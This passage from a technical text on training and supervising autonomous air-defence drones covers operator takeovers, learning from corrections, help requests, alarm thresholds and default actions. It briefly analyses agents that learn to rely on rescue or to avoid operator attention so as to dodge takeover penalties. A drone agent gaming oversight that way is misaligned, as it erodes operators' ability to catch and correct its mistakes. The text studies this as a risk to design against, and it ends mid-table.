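A low success rate may mean that the teaching is bad or that the task is hard, and the margin loss can help engineers tell which. If the demonstrations are consistent, training can bring the loss close to zero. If half of them turn left and half turn right in situations that look the same to the agent, the average loss cannot fall below 0.8, whatever values the network learns. A loss that stays high suggests that the teachers disagree or are using information the agent does not have. It can also mean that the network is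 too small or that λ₂ is too low, so engineers should look at the conflicting examples before blaming the teachers.

Bad feedback may show up as a growing gap between human reward and success rate. A drone that has learned to follow intruders because following earns human reward will collect more and more of it without stopping more intruders. Engineers therefore need to record human reward and success rate separately. Testing the drone from starting positions that no demonstration covered can reveal whether it relies too much on imitation, and training it with one teacher at a time can reveal a teacher whose advice makes it perform worse.

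A mistake that all the teachers share is harder to find. If every novice chases intruders across the terminal, the demonstrations agree with one another, the margin loss falls and the success rate may be high. Someone who knows the airport has to watch the flights to notice the problem.

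## Taking over from a drone and learning from the correction

Some mistakes that people notice while watching flights need correcting before the next round of training. In the airport simulator, the operator can intervene by taking over a drone while its agent is running. Engineers can then train the agent further on the recorded takeover (policy correction), so an intervention can rescue one flight and also improve later ones.

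### Who controls the drone

Each simulated drone has a ranked list of controllers. When a controller issues a change of speed or direction, it overrides every controller below it, as El Moujtahid and colleagues explain, and the operator ranks above the agent. Arabneydi and colleagues write the rule for one person and one agent as

u = h × (human action) + (1 − h) × (agent action)

Here u is the command the drone carries out, and h is 1 while the operator has control and 0 otherwise. Values in between would be dangerous, because the average of two sensible commands can be a bad one. For example, if the agent steers 30 degrees left to avoid a building and the operator steers 30 degrees right, an h of 0.5 would send the drone straight into it.

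Suppose an agent is chasing an intruder from behind, and the operator expects the intruder to turn north. The operator sets a waypoint 200 metres to the north, and h changes from 0 to 1. A simple path-following program flies the drone to that point by the shortest route it can manage. The drone arrives after about 20 seconds. Since no waypoints remain, h returns to 0 and the agent resumes control. The operator can prolong the takeover by adding waypoints or end it early by deleting them.

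The operator doesn't have to remember to hand the drone back, which is convenient with five drones to supervise. But for those 20 seconds the drone flies to the waypoint whatever the intruder does. If the operator has moved on to another drone, the log still records the first one as under human control, although nobody is watching it. Control also returns to the agent when the drone reaches the waypoint, even if the problem isn't over. The agent's twelve inputs include nothing about the takeover, so if the same wrong turn still looks best from the new position, the agent will repeat it.

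### Why corrections teach what demonstrations miss

Suppose an agent has learned only from demonstrations and, in the situations they cover, makes a mistake with probability ε at each step. A mistake takes it somewhere the teacher never went. In the worst case, it then does everything wrong until the end of the episode, so a first mistake at step t of an episode with T steps spoils T − t + 1 steps. Adding up the possibilities gives

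expected bad steps ≤ ε × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = ε × T(T + 1) ÷ 2

With ε at 0.001, an episode of 100 steps has up to about 5 bad steps, and one of 200 steps has up to about 20. Doubling the length quadruples this maximum because small errors compound.

If the agent has learned to recover within five steps, each mistake causes at most five bad steps. The limit becomes 5 × ε × T, or 0.5 bad steps in the shorter episode and 1 in the longer. To learn to recover, the agent needs examples of recovery from the situations its own mistakes create.

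The derivation applies only partly to the airport agents, because they also learn by trial and error and so experience their own mistakes. But an agent learning alone has to find each way to recover by chance, while a correction gives it an example to learn from.

Dataset aggregation, or DAgger, was an early way to collect such examples. The agent acts, a person records the right action for each situation it reached, and engineers add these labels to the original demonstrations, retrain the agent and repeat the cycle. Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018), in *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems*, point out that the person never controls the drone, so nobody prevents a crash. In an earlier quadrotor project that used DAgger, people labelled the flights afterwards from slowed-down video. Such labels may not distinguish a slight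 course correction from a sharp turn.

In human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), a person decides when to take over, flies the robot out of trouble and hands it back. Engineers add the takeover actions to the dataset and retrain. They also need to record who chose each action, because if a whole rescued flight went into the demonstration memory unmarked, the margin loss would train the agent to prefer its own mistake as well as the rescue. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which applies HG-DAgger to several robots at once, avoids this by marking every frame and using only human actions as examples to copy.

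The original demonstrations stay in the dataset because corrections alone would contain many emergencies and very little ordinary flying. *MoE-DAgger* (2026) retrained robots on the demonstrations plus about two minutes of corrections for each task. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot training data, describes clothes-folding experiments in which extra demonstrations helped less and less while corrections continued to help.

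In the airport project, Islam and colleagues compared 500 winning episodes each of corrected flights, human demonstrations and a trained agent's flights. The corrected flights covered 2,761 more distinct points on the map than the demonstrations and 4,116 more than the agent's flights. They think this variety helps explain why agents learned faster from corrections, a result covered in a later section. However, their comparison does not isolate the effect of variety, and positions alone cannot show whether the extra points were useful recoveries or detours.

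### A landing experiment from 2018

Goecks and colleagues tested whether corrections add something that more demonstrations would not. Four people used a joystick to teach a simulated quadrotor to land on a small pad on top of a vehicle. A landing counted as successful if the drone came down within half a metre of the pad's centre.

Each person trained agents in three ways, with totals of 4, 8, 12 and 20 episodes. They flew every episode themselves, only corrected the agent, or flew the first half of the episodes and corrected the agent in the second half. The agents always started from random behaviour. To correct an agent, the person held down a trigger, flew the drone, and released the trigger to return control. The agent updated its policy during the session by imitating the recorded human actions. Goecks and colleagues then gave each agent 100 test landings.

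With four episodes, the three methods did about equally well. With 20, agents that learned from demonstrations and then corrections landed successfully 90% of the time, compared with 76% for agents that learned only from demonstrations. They also needed 38% fewer recorded actions, about 1,575, or two and a half minutes of human flying. Corrections alone generally gave the worst results. An agent that starts out behaving randomly needs correcting in everything it does, so it makes sense to demonstrate the task before making corrections.

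For comparison, Goecks and colleagues trained an agent by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for a successful landing. With the same four controls as the human pilots, it could not land after 1,000 episodes. When the drone descended at a fixed speed and the agent controlled only roll and pitch, it landed every time after about 500 episodes. Simplifying the task can therefore replace some of the human teaching. The airport agents only choose between two turns and get a reward for closing in, so they probably need less human help than the full landing task suggests.

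The individual comparisons are uncertain because there were only four participants. At eight episodes, for example, the success rates were 75% and 54%, each with a standard error of about nine percentage points. The method also required a person to watch one drone the whole time, which an operator responsible for many drones cannot do.

### Learning from imperfect corrections

HG-DAgger assumes that every correction is worth copying. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Q-OIL* with eight people who supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three tasks. They used a trained agent's estimates to judge how much each action delayed the goal. By this measure, actions in demonstrations took 1.9 times as long as the best action, and corrections took 3.2 times as long. In 30% of the takeovers, the human left the robot further from its goal. The human's action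 was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the person.

Some of this difference may be stylistic. People and trained agents both succeeded in roughly 70% to 80% of attempts, but they sometimes used different strategies, such as grasping an object from opposite sides. An agent's estimates will tend to undervalue a strategy that it doesn't use.

Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore treat a correction as a hint about what to try. Their method, Q-OIL, adds a bonus to the reward at every corrected step, along with a weak incentive to imitate the correction. The bonus matters less as the agent improves and people intervene less often.

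A simple version of this would backfire, because reinforcement learning passes value back to earlier steps. With a bonus of 0.5 and a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, the step just before the takeover would gain 0.495, and the step ten steps before the takeover would gain about 0.45. The robot was getting into trouble during those steps, so it would learn to get into trouble more often.

Q-OIL prevents this by keeping two value estimates. The first, the task estimate, never includes the bonus. The second adds the bonus for the current step but takes the value of all later steps from the task estimate, so the bonus affects only the values of the corrected steps. In simulation, success stayed stable with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, whereas with a single estimate it fell as the bonus grew.

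On a real robot arm, Q-OIL had success rates 10% to 50% higher than the alternatives and needed almost 30% less human effort. A two-armed robot learned to put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 attempts, while a method combining imitation with ordinary reinforcement learning never succeeded. These are large differences, but one person did all the training on the single arm, and a robot arm can usually pause while its supervisor thinks.

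Other methods use takeovers differently:

- HIL-SERL stores corrections both with the demonstrations and with the robot's own experience, according to *UniIntervene++* (2026).
- RLIF gives a negative reward to the steps that led to a takeover, so it can learn from the timing of a correction even if the correction itself is poor.
- *OHP-RL* (2026) uses corrections to steer the policy updates directly.
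- *MILE* (2025) models when people choose to intervene, which lets it also learn from the times they leave the robot alone.

Learning from the absence of a takeover works only if the operator was watching the drone. When one operator supervises five drones, the lack of a correction may just mean that the operator was looking at another one. Engineers would need to record which drone the operator had selected, although selecting a drone is weak evidence of paying attention to it.

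### Experience and the timing of takeovers

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) studied 27 people supervising a simulated tracked robot as it explored tunnels. Eleven were novices, eleven had moderate experience and five were experienced. Everyone watched the same four recordings, in which the robot eventually got stuck or chose a bad route. They could intervene once in each by setting a waypoint, which ended the recording. The researchers then continued the simulation from that point and compared the area the robot explored with the area it would have explored alone.

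Novices intervened earliest, often because the robot had stopped or was close to a wall. People with moderate or extensive experience gave it more time to free itself. The most experienced group also placed waypoints more consistently and directed the robot away from the obstacle. In one scenario, novices and people with moderate experience sent it into a narrow tunnel where it was likely to have trouble.

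Interventions by the experienced and intermediate groups increased the area explored. Novices' interventions made no significant difference on average, and some made the result worse. In one scenario, the robot did better alone than with human help. It made one serious mistake, near the end, when it chose a tunnel it had already explored, and only a few people recognised and corrected this.

Confidence was a poor guide to skill. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence out of 10, novices averaged 7.0, experienced people 6.8 and the intermediate group 4.2. Confidence is therefore not a good reason to give an operator more authority to override the drones.

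The group of experienced operators was very small. Judging by its degrees of freedom, the statistical analysis also treated each person's four interventions as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. Even so, the results suggest that operators need practice judging when a robot will recover by itself.

Operators should do that practice with the drones they will supervise. One participant waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot got stuck, because it sometimes recovered by then. Waiting is reasonable in a tunnel, but an intruder flying at 50 metres per second would cover 500 to 1,000 metres in that time.

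### Late takeovers

When a person takes over from a drone late, the correction may save the flight but teach the drone the wrong lesson. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, give the example of a robot that veers off its path. If a person takes over just before it hits a tree, the robot learns to avoid trees but may not learn to stay on the path. An air-defence drone might similarly learn to make a last-moment turn without learning the earlier turn that would have made it unnecessary.

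Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of delay with a simulated humanoid and an expert program that intervened after different delays. Agents trained on the most delayed corrections failed about three times as often as those trained on the least delayed, even though the datasets were the same size.

The proposed remedy for human supervisors is to ask how late each takeover was, on a scale from 1 (a minor mistake) to 4 (too late to prevent a crash). Software then compares stretches of driving. If a distracted person intervened in one stretch and an attentive person did not intervene in another, the driving in the first was probably worse. The software learns a penalty for each action from many such comparisons, and the agent trains to avoid actions with high penalties as well as to imitate the corrections. Human experts supervised the agents in three simulated driving tasks.

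| Task | Failures with HG-DAgger | Failures with delay ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | 85% | 34% |
| Roundabout | 36% | 24% |
| Intersection | 45% | 40% |

A failure here means a collision, leaving the road or driving on the wrong side. The highway result, by far the best, came from more than 2,200 interventions. The highway failure rate rose to 58% with less accurate delay ratings, still well below HG-DAgger's.

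A late takeover may appear in a drone's log as a long period in which the distance to the intruder grows before h changes to 1. If the distance grew for 12 seconds before the operator acted, the delay may have been about 12 seconds. Engineers should also check the flight path, because a drone heading for a good interception point may briefly move away from the intruder.

Showing the operator what the robot is about to do could prevent some late takeovers. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) uses an extended-reality preview so that people can correct a movement before the robot makes it. A preview of a drone's next few seconds would help only if the operator had time to look at it.

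### Handovers, needless takeovers and conflicting commands

An operator who has been watching another drone may take control before understanding the situation. The log would then show hesitation followed by abrupt changes, such as three waypoints set and deleted within a few seconds. *Learning from Fleet Experience* filters out actions around the switch to human control for this reason. This protects the training data but does not help the operator control the drone during the switch.

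A drone's agent may also fail soon after the operator returns control if the drone is in a position that was rare in the agent's training. *ROVE* (2026) describes evidence from robots with dexterous hands that a mismatch at takeover can cause sudden jumps and worse behaviour afterwards. In a drone's log, this failure would appear as a second takeover soon after the first. Returning control only after the operator has seen the agent's next planned action would help.

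Needless takeovers are harder to find, because a successful takeover looks the same whether or not the drone needed help. Engineers can restart the simulation from the moment of the takeover and leave the agent in control, much as Jiang and colleagues did with their robot. Radar errors vary from run to run, so one replay is not enough. If the agent stops the intruder in 19 of 20 replays, the operator probably did not need to step in. A real flight cannot be rerun, but engineers can approximate it in the simulator.

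A needless takeover uses up attention that another drone may have needed. It can also make the agent worse if training replaces a good action with a poorer human one.

The 0-or-1 switch prevents the operator and the agent from steering at the same time, but they can still reverse each other's commands. For example, the operator sends the drone right, the agent resumes control and turns it left, and the operator sends it right again. The log then shows h alternating between 1 and 0 while the drone zigzags. Engineers can find the cause more easily if the log also records the commands the agent would have given during the takeover. The operator could end the conflict by keeping control until the agent's proposed command is acceptable, but would then have to attend to that drone for longer.

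Drones can also conflict with each other. The airport agents cannot perceive one another, so if the operator moves one defender east to cover a gap, another may fly to the same place and leave the west open. Each drone's log looks normal on its own, so engineers can see the mistake only when they plot all five paths together.

### Agents that learn to rely on rescue

An agent can learn to rely on the operator to rescue it even without a bonus for corrected steps. In the airport simulator, the reward for stopping the intruder is the same whether the agent or the operator was flying. If the agent makes a mistake and the operator stops the intruder a few steps later, a ten-step update like that of Hester and colleagues can credit the mistake with most of the reward. Cutting these updates off at takeover would prevent this.

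A useful warning sign is the share of time under human control. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) calculates it over the latest five episodes:

intervention fraction = steps under human control ÷ all steps

If an operator controls 150 of the 500 steps in five 100-step episodes, their share of the steps is 30%. If that share stays near 30% for hundreds of episodes while the team keeps winning, the agent may be relying on the operator to rescue it.

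A falling fraction is harder to interpret because the agent may be improving, or the operator may have begun to trust it and tolerate more mistakes, as Zhu and colleagues expect people to do.

RLIF's penalty for takeovers discourages the agent from relying on operators to rescue it, but it also penalizes good actions that a nervous operator interrupted. The agent has a reason to avoid takeovers, which isn't quite the same as avoiding mistakes. If operators mostly watch the drone nearest the intruder, an agent could reduce its penalties by staying farther from the intruder, but it would also make fewer interceptions.

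Engineers can check whether a drone relies on its operator by running the same episodes in simulation with takeovers switched off. If the team wins 90% of episodes with an operator and 60% without one, the operator accounts for 30 percentage points of the success rate. Repeating the comparison after each round of training shows whether the drone is learning to manage alone. If its success rate without help has not improved, it will be no safer when its radio link fails.

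## Deciding when a drone should call for a person

An operator can take over from a drone only after noticing that it needs help. Nobody can watch every drone all the time, so something has to direct the operator's attention to the right one. Drones can do this by requesting help, but only if their software detects trouble early enough for a person to act and doesn't raise so many alarms that the operator stops answering.

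### Who starts the takeover

Researchers call a takeover human-gated if the person decides when to start it, and robot-gated if the robot's software requests it. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) compared the two in *ThriftyDAgger* by having ten people each supervise three simulated robots threading a ring onto a peg. With the human-gated method, HG-DAgger, participants watched all three robots and stepped in when they saw fit. With the three robot-gated methods, they played a card-matching game until a robot requested help.

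SafeDAgger requests help when it predicts that the robot's action would differ a lot from the person's. LazyDAgger does the same but leaves the person in control for longer. ThriftyDAgger requests help when the situation is unfamiliar or failure looks likely.

| Method | Who starts the takeover | Takeovers | Human actions | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Person | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 |
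| SafeDAgger | Robot | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 |
| LazyDAgger | Robot | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 |

People completed almost twice as many tasks with ThriftyDAgger as with HG-DAgger while also playing a game. SafeDAgger did worse than HG-DAgger, so letting the robot decide when to ask for help is useful only if it asks at the right moments. The robots could wait for an answer, which a drone chasing an intruder cannot do.

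A team can use both kinds of takeover. In *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two people supervised twelve robots. One person walked among the robots and pressed a key when a robot needed help, and the other took over that robot remotely with a virtual-reality headset. Each key press also became a training example for a model that learned to request takeovers itself. Such a model may miss the same kinds of failure as the observer, because an unnoticed failure can end up among its examples of normal behaviour.

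### Signals of trouble

One common signal is how much the outputs differ among several networks trained on different samples of the same data. The networks tend to agree where they had many examples and disagree where they had few, so ThriftyDAgger uses their disagreement as a measure of novelty.

However, the networks can disagree about choices that don't matter. If a drone can pass a building safely on either side, and its teachers sometimes went left and sometimes right, the networks will disagree about which way to go. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, suspect that such disagreement made uncertainty a less useful signal when real people taught their robots than when a program did.

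A drone can also be in trouble in a thoroughly familiar situation. If it is 300 metres behind an intruder that flies at the same speed, the networks may all agree on flying straight ahead, and the drone will never catch up. ThriftyDAgger therefore has a separate network that estimates the chance of success:

risk = 1 − estimated chance of completing the task

After training with both signals, the simulated robot completed the task without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 49 when Hoque and colleagues removed either one.

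The agent should also take the stakes into account. A request is worthwhile when

chance of a mistake × harm of the mistake > cost of interrupting the operator

Suppose the chance of a mistake is 2%. If a mistake above the terminal would be 1,000 times as bad as an interruption, the expected harm from a mistake is 20 times the harm from interrupting someone, and the agent should request help. If a mistake above an empty field would be only 10 times as bad, the expected harm is a fifth of the harm from interrupting, and the agent should carry on. People have to supply these weights, as they do for the decision to engage.

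Engineers can train software to predict when a person would step in, rather than choosing the signals by hand. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, did this for a simulated car. Their method learns a score that is high where the agent's action differs from the expert's and falls as the agent improves. With 2,000 steps of expert help, the agent completed 82% of test drives, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger and 84% for the expert. The expert was a trained program, and human supervisors, who get tired and distracted, might give the method poorer examples to learn from.

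No single signal for calling a person works in every situation. *HECTOR* (2026), which presents a system for supervising robot fleets, assumes that no universal measure reliably predicts whether a plan will work when robots carry it out. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024) presents a system that predicts anomalies and calls a person, but warns that fast-changing tasks could be challenging for it. This limitation could matter in air defence, where conditions change quickly.

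The timing of a request for help matters as much as its accuracy. *VLA Handover* (2026) describes the trade-off for robots that call on a larger AI model: early calls waste help on robots that would have succeeded alone, and late ones come after a critical mistake or too close to the deadline. A human helper needs more warning because radio signals are delayed and people take time to decide. A request that comes too late may even do harm, because the log will show that the operator was warned, even though there was no time to act. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe this as an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

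### From a signal to a request

The robot requests help when the signal exceeds a threshold. ThriftyDAgger sets this threshold from the share of time steps in which the supervisor is willing to receive a request. If that share is 1%, the software takes the risk scores from all the situations the robot has been in and picks the value that only 1% of them exceed. It sets the threshold for novelty in the same way.

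Two signals, each with a budget of 1% of steps, can produce almost twice as many requests as one. In the ring task, novelty triggered requests in 1.15% of steps and risk in 0.79%, for a combined 1.94%. At that rate, five drones acting once a second would make about ten requests in 100 seconds. If each request took 15 seconds to handle, the operator would need 150 seconds to handle the requests from that 100-second period.

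A budget also limits the workload regardless of the danger. If the thresholds were set during quiet weeks, every drone might exceed them at once in an attack. Raising them to stay within the budget would reduce requests just when mistakes are most likely.

*ASkDAgger* (Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the user choose a goal, such as requesting help for 90% of the agent's mistakes. The software records how uncertain the agent was when it turned out to be right or wrong, and keeps adjusting the threshold to meet the goal. In a test on handwritten digits, it maintained all nine levels tested. But it needs recent examples of mistakes, at least 15 in the robot experiments. Airport operators would hope never to have that many, so most would have to come from simulation.

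### A false-alarm example

Software that flags suspicious tracks for the operator needs a threshold too. Suppose 10 of 1,000 tracks are hostile, and the software flags 95% of hostile tracks (its sensitivity) and 5% of harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). It will raise

10 × 0.95 + 990 × 0.05 = 9.5 + 49.5 = 59 alarms

Only 9.5 of the 59 alarms, or 16%, are real. About half the time, the first four alarms will all be false. An operator who sees this could reasonably start to disregard alarms, even though nothing is wrong with the software.

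Moving the threshold trades false alarms for missed attackers. The middle row below repeats the example above, and the other two show what a lower and a higher threshold might do.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Alarms | Share that are real | Hostile tracks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 20% | 208 | 5% | 0.1 |
| Middle | 95% | 5% | 59 | 16% | 0.5 |
| High | 80% | 1% | 18 | 45% | 2.0 |

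Raising the threshold from middle to high avoids about 40 false alarms but misses 1.5 more attackers, or roughly 26 false alarms avoided for each extra attacker missed. If checking an alarm takes ten seconds, checking 26 takes less than five minutes, and catching an attacker is well worth that time.

That reasoning assumes that the operator checks every alarm. If distrust leads the operator to skip half of them at random, he or she will check only 4.75 hostile tracks on average at the middle threshold. At the high threshold, an operator who answered every alarm would check 8, so the less sensitive software could give the better defence.

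The right threshold also depends on how quickly the tracks arrive. If 1,000 tracks arrive over a year, 59 alarms are about one a week, and a low threshold is practical. If they arrive in ten minutes, the operator gets an alarm about every ten seconds and has no time for anything else.

A second check can reduce false alarms with a smaller increase in missed attackers. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) first flags anything unusual in a robot's camera images, then uses a vision-language model to discard anything harmless. Suppose a similar filter for tracks kept 90% of the real alarms and 10% of the false ones. The 59 alarms would fall to 13.5, of which 63% would be real, and missed attackers would rise from 0.5 to about 1.5. The benefit would be smaller if both checks made the same mistakes.

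### Sharing a few operators among many drones

The average load on a shared operator is easy to estimate:

share of time busy = number of robots × time helping one robot ÷ running time of one robot

*Reverse to Advance* (2026) applies this to measurements from a single robot and estimates that ten robots would keep one operator busy 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. It also warns that such averages put no limit on how many robots need help at once. The simple fan-out estimate has the same weakness.

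Fleet-DAgger gives a rule for assigning people to robots. At every time step, software scores each robot's priority. Anyone already helping a robot stays for a minimum time, and for longer if the robot's priority remains high. Anyone who is free goes to the highest-priority robot without a helper. A robot with a priority of zero gets no help, even if someone is free.

The best-performing version puts robots that have failed and cannot continue first, then uncertain robots, then those at risk of failing. This order would be wrong for air defence, because a crashed drone can wait while a person attends to one that is about to engage a police drone.

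Hoque and colleagues judge such rules by the return on human effort:

return on human effort = (people ÷ robots) × total reward ÷ (1 + total human time)

In simulations with 100 robots and 10 supervisors, the best version scored up to 8.8 times as high as the alternatives. The supervisors were programs that could switch between robots instantly and always assessed the situation correctly. With four real robot arms and two people, the advantage was small.

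The measure can also rise when the defence gets worse. Suppose 10 people and 100 drones stop 600 intruders using 200 units of human time. The return is 0.1 × 600 ÷ 201, or about 0.30. If they use half the time and stop 550, the return rises to about 0.54, although 50 more intruders get through. An air-defence team should set a minimum success rate before trying to save human time.

Operators also differ in skill and workload. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (Genua, Boguslavskii and Li, 2026) assigns each robot's failure to the operator with the highest expected reward, given the operator's record, the urgency and everyone's current workload. In simulations and user studies, robots spent less time idle than when failures were assigned at random. An airport could use a similar rule to send identification questions to whoever knows the local police flights.

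*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) points out that an agent may still find the answer itself after asking a person. A drone could request help identifying an object, keep flying towards it for a better picture, and withdraw the request if the picture is enough to identify it. The paper also notes that the person should take the most important question first if only they can answer, all answers take equally long and the agents have nothing else to do. Deadlines can change this order. A very important question with 60 seconds left can wait while the operator answers a less important one with ten seconds left.

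### An agent that advises the operator

Software can also help the operator choose among requests. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated search for missing people. One operator supervised six drones that scanned a town and sent alerts about possible victims and malfunctions. The advising agent listed up to three actions it predicted would help most, such as answering a particular alert or changing a detection threshold, and the operator could ignore them.

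The study had 40 participants in two batches. The first batch worked without advice, and the researchers varied recordings of their missions to create about 1,000 synthetic ones. They then trained a model on these to predict the long-term value of each action. People in the second batch did four 20-minute missions, two with advice and two without. Half of them had the advice first.

With the agent's advice, teams found 20% more targets and searched 26% more of the area. Operators also changed the search settings more often, an average of 6.75 times instead of 2.25, and 4.25 of those changes came directly from the advice. Their workload on the NASA-TLX questionnaire was about the same, 57.5 with advice and 58.9 without. Participants thought they could manage 7.5 drones with advice and 6.8 without.

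The evidence for the extra targets is fairly weak. The p-value was 0.04 in a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would usually give about twice that. The evidence for the larger area searched is stronger, with a p-value of 0.002. Searching for missing people also differs from air defence because there are no enemy decoys and an alert can wait a minute without ruining the search. The study supports using software to rank an operator's tasks, but it doesn't show that the ranking would remain reliable against an enemy trying to mislead the software.

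### What the operator needs to see

An operator with 20 seconds to answer needs to know which drone sent the request, what it will do if approved, what the evidence is, how much time is left and what will happen if they don't answer. Most of this should fit on one screen, because searching for a camera picture could take up half the time.

Showing the agent's plan saves the person work. In Luijkx and colleagues' system, the robot presents its intended action when it requests help, so the person can approve a good plan instead of demonstrating one. This works better for decisions such as choosing a target than for continuous steering. However, the person can also easily approve a bad plan without checking it, as the earlier study of drone explanations suggests.

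In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) built a mixed-reality display for operators of drones that inspect buildings. The operator wears a headset and sees a three-dimensional model of the site, a flat map and a list of each drone's status. The selected drone appears in detail and the others as simple markers. An early version automatically zoomed in on the selected drone and followed it, but pilots lost track of the wider mission, so the final version moves the view more gently.

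Six experienced pilots each supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones for seven minutes at a time. The researchers paused the simulation, hid the display and asked questions such as how many drones had stopped and why.

| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' status (maximum 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of the mission (maximum 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
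| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

Fifteen drones still covered the most points in total, about 480 compared with 200 for five. But the pilots knew much less about each drone's state, and several described leaving the drones alone until an alert came. Pilots therefore need good alerts even when they have a good display. Only six pilots took part, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

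The layout of alerts matters too. Barr and colleagues first put the drones' alerts and the agent's advice in separate tabs, but operators felt pressed to deal with the alerts and often missed important advice. The final design therefore put both in one list, with different colours. The agent's advice still took a few seconds to update, which would be a long wait with a fast intruder approaching.

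### When nobody answers

Every request needs a default action that the drone takes if no answer comes in time. For a request to engage, the main options for this default are to hold position, keep tracking, retreat or engage.

| Default | If the object is an attacker | If it is a police drone |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | It gains 200 metres in 20 seconds at 10 m/s | It flies on |
| Track | The defender can still engage it later | It flies on with a defender nearby |
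| Retreat | It gets through unless another defender is close | It flies on |
| Engage | The defender may stop it | The defender may destroy it |

Tracking is usually the best default because it gives the operator more time and keeps the other choices open. Holding is less useful, especially for fixed-wing drones like those in the airport simulator, which would have to circle. Retreat makes sense when the drone has a fault or limitation, such as a low battery or being unable to determine its position.

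Tracking only postpones the decision, since the intruder eventually reaches the zone, so the commander has to decide beforehand what the drone will do if the operator hasn't answered by then. If the drone engages without an answer, the operator in effect has only a veto, which may be acceptable for very fast targets in closed airspace. At a civil airport in peacetime, a drone that gets no answer should keep following the intruder and alert a second person.

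Existing systems mostly wait or withdraw. In Xu and colleagues' simulation, drones without the pilot's attention continue by themselves, and hold position or return home if they have a serious problem. Barr and colleagues' drone stops after a high-confidence detection until the operator responds. If its confidence is low, it scans around the object and drops the alert unless its confidence rises. Dropping an alert is riskier in air defence, because an attacker who knows the rule could try to stay just below the high-confidence threshold.

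An enemy could also send decoys to trigger more requests than the operators can answer. The drones would then follow their defaults in most engagements, so commanders should choose those defaults as if no operator will answer.

### The agent that never calls

All of this fails if an agent is wrong but its signals show nothing unusual. Gaube and colleagues distinguish handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits, from error detection, in which a person identifies that the system's behaviour is inadequate. Requests from the agent help with handover, but they help with error detection only when the agent's software can detect the error.

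KataGo, the Go program, rated its chances of winning above 99% until shortly before it lost, so a call for help based on that estimate would rarely have come in time. Cai and colleagues show a similar failure in their driving simulator. When a car in front turned suddenly, the expert judged that the agent needed help, but the disagreement among the agent's networks stayed below the threshold for requesting it. Later, the same signal triggered a request for help on a curve that the agent was handling correctly.

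A separate failure detector can help, but it may fail in the same unfamiliar conditions as the agent. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) studies detectors that read a robot policy's internal activity to predict whether it will fail. Engineers set the alarm threshold using past runs, so it becomes unreliable when the lighting, objects or wording of the instructions change. The researchers added altered scenes and instructions to the detector's training and calibration.

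This improved the detector, but not enough to rely on it. Its score, from 0 to 1, combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are real. For one policy on a real robot arm, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.54, but raising an alarm on every run would have scored 0.73 because more than half of the runs failed. For a second policy, the improved detector scored 0.81, slightly better than the 0.77 for an alarm on every run.

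Some requests should therefore not depend on the agent's confidence. A rule can require a person's approval for every engagement above the terminal, or whenever radar and camera disagree about what an object is. An agent that confidently mistakes a police drone for an attacker would still have to wait for that approval.

Random checks can find mistakes that no rule anticipates. Luijkx and colleagues send a fixed share of the agent's decisions to the person however confident it is:

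share of mistakes caught = s + p × (1 − s)

Here s is the share of mistakes that the uncertainty signal catches, and p is the share of decisions checked at random. If s is 90% and p is 20%, the two methods together catch 92% of mistakes. For confident mistakes s is close to zero, so the random checks catch only about 20% of them. When the agent learns from the checked decisions, the software replays confident mistakes more often than other examples.

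Interrupting an operator for one in five correct decisions would be too disruptive during an attack, but staff can check recorded flights afterwards. If the drones make a confident mistake in one flight out of 200 and staff review a fifth of the recordings, the drones will make about five such mistakes per 1,000 flights and staff will find one of them on average.

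## Testing whether the human-agent team works

Staff who review recorded flights can find individual mistakes, but the recordings don't show whether the defence would have done better or worse without its operator. Finding that out requires an experiment in which people, agents and mixed teams face the same attacks. The airport project came closest to this. It produced fairly strong evidence that agents learn well from human corrections, but its reported results don't include how often an operator and a trained agent stopped the intruder together.

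### The airport experiment

Islam and colleagues trained agents in the simple and complex versions of the airport scenario. After every 100 training episodes, they ran 30 test episodes with random exploration switched off and measured the share the defenders won. They trained each type of agent five times and averaged the results.

Some agents learned alone, while others also learned from recorded flights by people, by a trained agent, or by a trained agent that people corrected as it flew. The researchers compared the agents with a hand-written program, which flew towards the intruder and either cut across its path or followed it, and with the people who gave the demonstrations, each of whom controlled all five drones. The table combines their results with the final success rates in Islam's 2024 thesis, which reanalyses the same experiments.

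| Who defended the airport | Simple scenario | Complex scenario |
|---|---|---|
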